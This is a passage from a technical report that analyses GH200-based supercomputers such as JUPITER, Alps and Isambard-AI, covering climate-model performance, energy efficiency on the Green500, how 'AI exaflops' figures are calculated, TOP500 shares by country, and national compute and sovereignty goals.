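The central part of the atmosphere model had 2,728 lines of Fortran, more than half of which were instructions for particular processors or duplicates of other lines. The programmers cut it to about 1,400 lines of plain Fortran and used DaCe, a compiler framework from ETH Zurich, to generate the GPU version, which ran faster than the hand-tuned code.

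The usual measure of a climate model's speed is the number of days it simulates in one day of computing:

| Superchips | Machine | Simulated days per day | Speed per superchip, relative to the smallest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | JUPITER | 32.7 | 100% |
| 4,096 | JUPITER | 59.5 | 91% |
| 8,192 | Alps | 91.8 | 70% |
| 20,480 | JUPITER | 145.7 | 45% |

The model ran 4.5 times as fast on ten times as many superchips. Spreading the same globe over more GPUs leaves each with fewer cells, and eventually with too little work to use it fully. In the largest run, each GPU had about 16,000 columns of air. In tests with 10 km cells, speed had levelled off by the time each GPU had about 11,000 columns.

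Long climate studies are more productive when several copies of the model run at once. Klocke and colleagues estimate that a single run on all 24,576 superchips of the full JUPITER would simulate about 150 days per day of computing. Six simultaneous runs on 4,096 superchips each would simulate a combined 357 days. The team proposed using six runs to study two scenarios of future warming over 30 years, with three runs of each to separate the trend from chance variation. That would occupy the entire machine for about half a year, a long time for a computer that many other fields share.

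The speeds come from runs that each simulated just three hours, which took 74 seconds at the top speed. The timing excluded start-up and any output during the run. Real studies have to save results, and writing 7,031 gibibytes of ocean data to disk at the end of a run on about 8,000 superchips took roughly 35 seconds. The researchers planned a 13-month simulation with the same code, which would better test the machine's everyday performance.

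JUPITER's size explains much of the progress over earlier work. ICON had simulated 69 days per day at 1.25 km on almost all of LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland with AMD GPUs, but without vegetation and ocean biology. With those parts added, ICON ran 2.1 times as fast on JUPITER, but JUPITER is also 2.6 times as fast as LUMI on HPL. The GH200's particular contribution was to let the ocean biology run without taking time from the GPUs.

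### Does joining the processors save energy?

The GH200 can be expected to save energy because NVLink-C2C uses little power, Grace has low-power memory, and Hopper can draw whatever part of the shared power budget Grace leaves unused. GH200 machines also held the first four places on the Green500 in June 2026, but all four are small. The leader, KAIROS at the University of Toulouse, has only 64 superchips. The third-placed system, an extension of the German climate computer Levante, fits in a single rack, according to DKRZ (2025), the centre that runs it.

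The table below uses the June 2026 figures from TOP500. The last column divides each machine's HPL speed by the power in its entry.

| System | Processors | HPL, petaflops | Green500, gigaflops per watt | HPL speed divided by listed power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | GH200 | 3.0 | 73.3 | 66 |
| ROMEO-2025 | GH200 | 9.9 | 70.9 | 62 |
| Levante GPU extension | GH200 | 6.7 | 69.4 | 61 |
| Isambard-AI phase 1 | GH200 | 7.4 | 68.8 | 63 |
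| Capella | H100 and AMD CPUs | 24.1 | 68.1 | 54 |
| JUPITER | GH200 | 1,000 | 63.3 | 63 |
| Alps | GH200 | 434.9 | 61.0 | 61 |
| El Capitan | AMD MI300A | 1,809 | 60.9 | 61 |
| MareNostrum 5 | H100 and Intel CPUs | 175.3 | 48.3 | 42 |

Capella, a Dresden cluster with separate CPUs and GPUs, beats both JUPITER and Alps on the official figures. Otus, a smaller German cluster that also combines H100s with AMD CPUs, reached 68.2. These results seem to show that joining CPUs and GPUs makes no difference.

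For JUPITER, Alps and El Capitan, the official efficiency figure agrees with the one in the last column, which is calculated from HPL speed and listed power. Capella's official figure is a quarter higher than the calculated one, and those of the four small GH200 machines are several points higher. Their operators probably submitted a second run tuned for efficiency, which the Green500 allows. A processor at a lower clock speed can also use a lower voltage, so its power falls faster than its speed and its efficiency score can rise. By the calculated figures, KAIROS is only slightly ahead of JUPITER, and Capella is well behind.

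Energy efficiency also tends to fall slightly as machines with the same technology get larger, according to TOP500 (2026). Jülich's test machine, JEDI, has the same design as JUPITER, but its HPL run used only 96 superchips. It reached 72.7 gigaflops per watt (TOP500, 2025), 15% more than JUPITER. Each of its superchips averaged about 47 teraflops, compared with JUPITER's 42.5, probably because they spent less time waiting for data from other nodes.

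Machines with the same hardware can differ widely in energy efficiency. DeltaAI, at the University of Illinois, uses the same HPE nodes as Isambard-AI phase 1 but reached 48.6 gigaflops per watt, 20 fewer than phase 1 did. That gap is larger than most gaps between different kinds of chip, so comparing any two machines is weak evidence of which chip is more efficient.

Comparing only large machines is fairer, because they differ less in size and are less often specially tuned. Among the first hundred systems on the June 2026 list, the seven GH200 machines above 50 petaflops achieve 51 to 63 gigaflops per watt. The eight machines of that size with H100s or H200s and separate CPUs achieve 37 to 48. JUPITER is 31% more efficient than MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, the most useful of those eight for comparison because it uses the same Eviden cabinets as JUPITER.

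This is fairly strong evidence that large GH200 machines use less energy, at least on HPL, but the cause is less clear. HPL hardly uses the link between CPU and GPU, so the link can't explain much of the difference. JUPITER's 680-watt limit is a form of tuning, and a similar limit would make an H100 machine more efficient too. Several of the H100 and H200 systems also use standard eight-GPU servers with two Intel CPUs that draw a lot of power. AMD's MI300A, which puts CPU cores and a GPU in one package with a single shared memory, is just as efficient. HPC7, an MI300A machine that the Italian energy company Eni owns, reached 65.4 gigaflops per watt at 571.5 petaflops, making it more efficient than every GH200 machine above 25 petaflops.

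For climate models, much of the energy saving comes from using GPUs instead of CPUs. When Klocke and colleagues ran a simpler version of ICON on the older parts of Levante, the CPU nodes needed 4.4 times as much power as the GPU nodes to finish in the same time. The GPUs were A100s, the generation before Hopper, and were paired with separate CPUs.

Measuring what the link between Grace and Hopper contributes requires programs that use it heavily. Ahmed and colleagues took such measurements on JUPITER in 2026 while training models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters to understand video. They read each node's power sensors ten times a second and kept the number of training samples fixed, so that every configuration did the same amount of useful work. Some runs kept the optimizer on the Hopper GPU, some moved it to the Grace CPU and made Hopper wait for it, and some used SuperOffload, which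 lets both processors work at once.

Overlapping the work in this way cut the energy for a training run by up to 9 to 14%, with little change in training time. Recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them saved up to 13%. The fastest settings did not always use the least energy, and moving data often mattered more than arithmetic. One of SuperOffload's developers took part in the study, so an independent repeat would be useful. The savings are relative to other ways of using a GH200, and Ahmed and colleagues did not run the same training on H100 servers. The slower PCIe link on those servers would make this kind of offloading less attractive, but a different setup there might not need offloading at all.

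## How much the GH200 machines count in national totals of AI computing power

Governments often present these machines as additions to national AI computing power, but the size of the addition depends heavily on the measure used. Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 superchips, reached about 0.22 exaflops on the HPL benchmark, while British policymakers count it as 21 AI exaflops. Together, the GH200 machines account for about 14% of the HPL speed on the TOP500 list but less than half a percent of the world's AI chips.

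### Where the 21 AI exaflops come from

The AI exaflops figure is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed on NVIDIA's datasheet, not a speed measured by running a program. The peak speed used is usually the 3.958 petaflops that a GH200 could reach in FP8 with sparsity. For 5,448 superchips, that comes to 21.6 exaflops. The official figure of 21 is either rounded down or covers only the 5,280 superchips of phase 2, which come to 20.9.

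The figure for Venado is calculated the same way. TechSpot's *Los Alamos' Nvidia-powered Venado supercomputer trades accuracy for efficiency* gives 10 exaflops for 2,560 superchips, and multiplying the number of superchips by the performance of each gives 10.1.

Other choices of arithmetic produce very different totals for Isambard-AI:

| What is counted | Isambard-AI, exaflops |
|---|---|
| FP8 peak with sparsity | 21.6 |
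| FP8 peak without sparsity | 10.8 |
| FP16 peak without sparsity | 5.4 |
| FP16 matrix multiplication, at the speed measured on one GPU in Alps | 3.3 |
| HPL in FP64, both phases | 0.22 |

Few developers prune large models in the way that sparsity requires, so the second row is a fairer peak than the first. Even the second row is probably too high for a machine with a tight power limit. In the June 2026 TOP500 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), the theoretical FP64 peak that Alps's operators reported works out at 55 teraflops per superchip, compared with 67 in NVIDIA's datasheet. The chips in Alps presumably run at lower clock speeds than the datasheet assumes, which would also reduce their FP8 peak.

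The HPL-MxP test is closer to AI work than HPL is. It solves the same kind of equations but does most of the arithmetic with lower-precision numbers, then refines the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. JUPITER reached 7.92 exaflops on HPL-MxP, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), nearly eight times its HPL speed. Multiplying the number of chips in JUPITER by each chip's peak FP8 speed gives 93 AI exaflops, about twelve times its HPL-MxP result.

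How machines compare also depends on the test. LineShine, the Chinese computer that leads the TOP500, is 2.2 times as fast as JUPITER on HPL but only level with it on HPL-MxP. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, has about 4,100 Blackwell GPUs. Each GPU reaches 33 teraflops on HPL, against 42.5 for one of JUPITER's superchips, but is 2.4 times as fast as the superchip on HPL-MxP. A government that counts in HPL petaflops will therefore underestimate its newest AI chips.

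Grace's memory and the fast link to it make almost no difference to any of these figures, so a GH200 counts practically the same as an H100 in a national total.

### Chip counts from the TOP500

TOP500 doesn't publish the number of chips in each machine, but dividing the core count by 204, as for JUPITER, gives the number of superchips for most GH200 entries. TOP500 lists Alps with 2,121,600 cores, which works out to 10,400 superchips.

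That is fewer than the 10,752 CSCS installed. The core count covers only the nodes that took part in the HPL run, so this method gives a minimum. It also gives 2,360 superchips for Venado, which has 2,560.

The method can be adapted to servers with separate CPUs. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the list, uses H100s in servers with two 48-core CPUs for every eight GPUs. Each GPU therefore counts as 144 cores (12 CPU cores plus 132 multiprocessors), and Eagle's 2,073,600 cores correspond to 14,400 GPUs. The core counts of two GH200 entries, Santos Dumont in Brazil and Tigris at the Rochester Institute of Technology, are not multiples of 204. Those machines may include other processors, or their operators may have counted cores differently.

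The table below groups the GH200 machines by country. It combines HANGANG's November 2026 result with the other machines' results from the June list, as given by Meuer and colleagues and by TOP500. Only the first three ranks are from November, and HANGANG's entry will have moved most of the others down by at least one place.

| Country | Machines | HPL, petaflops | Superchips in the HPL runs | Rank of the largest |
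|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | JUPITER, Levante GPU extension | 1,006.8 | 23,712 | 5 |
| Switzerland | Alps | 434.9 | 10,400 | 10 |
| South Korea | HANGANG | 342.6 | up to 8,336 | 12 |
| Britain | Isambard-AI, phases 1 and 2 | 223.9 | 5,208 | 13 (June) |
| Saudi Arabia | Shaheen III | 122.8 | 2,816 | 22 (June) |
| United States | Venado, DeltaAI, Tigris | 121.7 | 2,968 without Tigris | 26 (June) |
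| France | CEA-HE, ROMEO-2025, KAIROS | 103.7 | 2,984 | 29 (June) |
| Greece | DAEDALUS | 85.7 | 2,016 | 31 (June) |
| Sweden | Arrhenius | 66.8 | 1,520 | 42 (June) |
| Japan | Miyabi-G | 46.8 | 1,088 | 52 (June) |
| Finland | Roihu-G | 23.5 | 528 | 91 (June) |
| Poland | Helios | 19.1 | 440 | 116 (June) |
| Brazil | Santos Dumont | 14.3 | unclear | 141 (June) |
| Slovakia | PERUN | 13.9 | 304 | 145 (June) |
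| Norway | Olivia | 13.2 | 304 | 154 (June) |
| Company machines | Discovery 6 (ExxonMobil), HPE's own system | 167.1 | 4,016 | 17 (June) |

HANGANG's figure comes from its parts list. In May 2025, KISTI (2025) announced a contract with HPE for 8,496 GPUs. *KISTI-6*, a page of technical notes on the machine, lists 20 nodes that use H200s and gives two different numbers of GH200 nodes, 2,084 and 2,048. If each H200 node holds eight GPUs, only the higher number matches the contract, because 2,084 nodes with four superchips each make 8,336 GPUs and the H200 nodes add 160.

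The HANGANG contract was worth 382.5 billion won, including 78 billion for five years of maintenance. KISTI expected the machine to rank in the world's top ten. 이데일리's *국가 슈퍼컴 6호기 '한강' 세계 순위 12위 기록* (2026) reported that by the time HANGANG began running in early November 2026, LineShine and Eni's HPC7 had joined the list above it, and it ranked twelfth.

### Fourteen percent of a partial list

The machines in the table total 2,807 petaflops, which is 14.3% of the 19.57 exaflops that 翁 gives for the whole November list. Without the two company machines, the share is 13.5%. JUPITER accounts for more than a third of the GH200 total.

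This sum is accurate only if the older machines' results have not changed since June, and it may miss small machines added to the list since then. Otherwise it should be nearly complete. NVIDIA counted 26 systems with Grace CPUs on the June list. The table includes 22 of them, and three more are Blackwell machines that also use Grace, which leaves one unaccounted for.

The combined speed of all 500 machines on the TOP500 list rose by 0.84 exaflops between June and November, and HANGANG's result equals two-fifths of that increase. Only 27 systems were new, which TOP500 (2026) called the lowest number ever recorded.

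The number could be low even while the world kept buying GPUs, because a machine gets onto the TOP500 only if its owner runs HPL and submits the result. A cloud company has little reason to take thousands of GPUs away from paying customers to do so. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* describes the list as the five hundred machines that "happened to submit benchmark results". Eagle, the highest-ranked cloud system, dates from 2023. The list also lacks some large Chinese machines. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class systems but no longer took part. LineShine appeared in June 2026, but no other large Chinese machine had followed by November.

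Counting all AI chips gives a very different result. As 翁 reports, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI computing power equals more than 15 million H100s, and that five American cloud companies held about 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Analysts add up chips of different speeds by converting them to "H100-equivalents", and a GH200 counts as about one.

The public GH200 machines in the table have about 63,000 superchips, or 0.4% of the estimated world total of 15 million H100-equivalents. JUPITER has 0.16%, and Isambard-AI has 0.04%. The five cloud companies have more than 10 million H100-equivalents, about 450 times as many as JUPITER. If the estimate of 15 million also dates from the end of 2025, the world total was probably much larger by November 2026, and all these shares smaller.

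NVIDIA put the number of Grace CPUs shipped at nearly 2.5 million. The GH200s in the table's public machines account for less than 3% of them, and most of the rest are presumably in Blackwell racks.

### Britain's 420 AI exaflops

In January 2025 the British government announced that it would expand its AI Research Resource (AIRR) at least twentyfold by 2030 (UK government, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*). It later put the target at 420 AI exaflops. *UK Unveils £2 Billion Compute Roadmap to Secure AI Leadership* (Werner, 2025) gives the starting point as 21 AI exaflops, so the baseline is essentially Isambard-AI.

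Most of Isambard-AI was not yet running in January 2025. Phase 1 had 168 superchips, or about 0.7 AI exaflops, and Dawn, a Cambridge machine with Intel GPUs, added about 1. Twenty times the capacity researchers could then use would have been about 33 AI exaflops, so the government chose a much higher baseline than its wording required.

Progress since then is hard to establish. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an undated map of public facilities, lists 22 published AI exaflops, 21 from Isambard-AI and 1 from Dawn. By that count, one GH200 machine provides about 95% of Britain's public AI computing power.

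The number of chips Britain would need to reach 420 AI exaflops depends on the precision at which operations are counted. At 8 bits, the precision behind Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops, it would take about 106,000 GH200s, far more than all the machines in the table contain, or roughly 42,000 Blackwell GPUs. Amazon's plan for Project Ceiba came to almost 420 exaflops with only 20,736 Blackwell GPUs, but that total counted 4-bit operations. If officials accepted 4-bit figures, about 21,000 of these GPUs would be enough, but part of the apparent growth per chip would come from the change in precision, which doubles each GPU's rating.

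The budget is another reason to check how AI exaflops are counted. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* commits over £1 billion to the expansion, or about £2.5 million for each additional AI exaflop. Isambard-AI's hardware cost over £9 million per AI exaflop, so the price would have to fall by nearly three-quarters. That seems achievable with newer chips, and easier still if exaflops are counted at 4-bit precision.

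Britain's target of expanding AIRR twentyfold in five years requires growth of about 80% a year. The world's AI computing power has been growing faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that the amount added each quarter is multiplying by 2.5 each year. If that continued for five years, the world total would grow roughly a hundredfold, and AIRR's share of it would fall by about four-fifths even if Britain met its target. Shortages of electricity or money could slow global growth well before then.

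The roadmap also mentions £44 billion of private investment in British AI data centres over the previous 12 months. Some of that is presumably for buildings and power, and some may never be spent. But it is 22 times the roadmap's public budget of up to £2 billion, so most of the AI computing power in Britain in 2030 will probably belong to companies.

In its November 2026 announcement, EuroHPC JU instead emphasized JUPITER's fifth place on the TOP500 and the presence of all its operational supercomputers on the list. The ranking is based on measured speed on HPL and suits machines that also run climate models. It is of little use for comparing JUPITER with the companies that train the largest AI models, because most of their GPUs are not on the list.

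### Access, control and American chips

The machines' small shares of national totals matter less to researchers than to ministers comparing countries. A university group must pay to use Microsoft's GPUs, so its research depends on how much public capacity exists and how much of it one project can get. Isambard-AI offers up to 48 million GPU-hours a year. Training Apertus 70B takes at least 2.9 million GPU-hours, and probably many more in practice, so a national machine of this size could support several such projects a year alongside smaller work. Few academic groups could have afforded to rent as many GPUs at once as CSCS gave the Apertus team.

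Public machines are also spread more widely than the companies' computing power. The table lists 15 countries, and in Slovakia or Norway, whether researchers can train a medium-sized model in their own country may depend on a few hundred superchips. That number is too small to train a model that could compete with those of the leading companies. Training one would be difficult even on JUPITER, because all its other work would have to stop for months.

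Claims of national control are harder to assess. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity*, the British government wants to rely less on foreign computing power. In HPE's *Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information selects Hewlett Packard Enterprise* (2025), KISTI's president, Sik Lee, spoke of achieving "sovereign AI innovation" with HPE, AMD and NVIDIA, all American companies.

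These aims are partly compatible. Once a GH200 machine is running in Bristol or Daejeon, the national centre decides who uses it, what data stays on it and which projects go first. A foreign cloud company could raise its prices or withdraw its service, but taking back an installed supercomputer would be much harder. The centre still depends on its suppliers when it needs spare parts, software support or a replacement. A buyer can also be vulnerable before delivery, as KAUST was when it waited two years for Shaheen III's GPUs.

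China has gone further towards independence, largely because American export controls left it little choice. LineShine has no GPUs. According to 翁, it uses Chinese LX2 processors, each with 304 Arm-based cores, as well as a Chinese network and Chinese system software. It is the fastest computer on the list, but its HPL entry lists 42 megawatts of power, compared with 16 for JUPITER. The two machines are level on HPL-MxP, which uses lower-precision arithmetic, so LineShine may need well over twice the electricity for such work, although better software could narrow the gap.

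Most governments are unlikely to follow that route soon. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute, has already installed ROQUO, which uses NVIDIA's GB200 Blackwell superchip and ranked 106th on the TOP500 list in June 2026. Alice Recoque, due in 2027, will use AMD processors. This will make EuroHPC less dependent on NVIDIA, but EuroHPC's largest machines will still need American chips.
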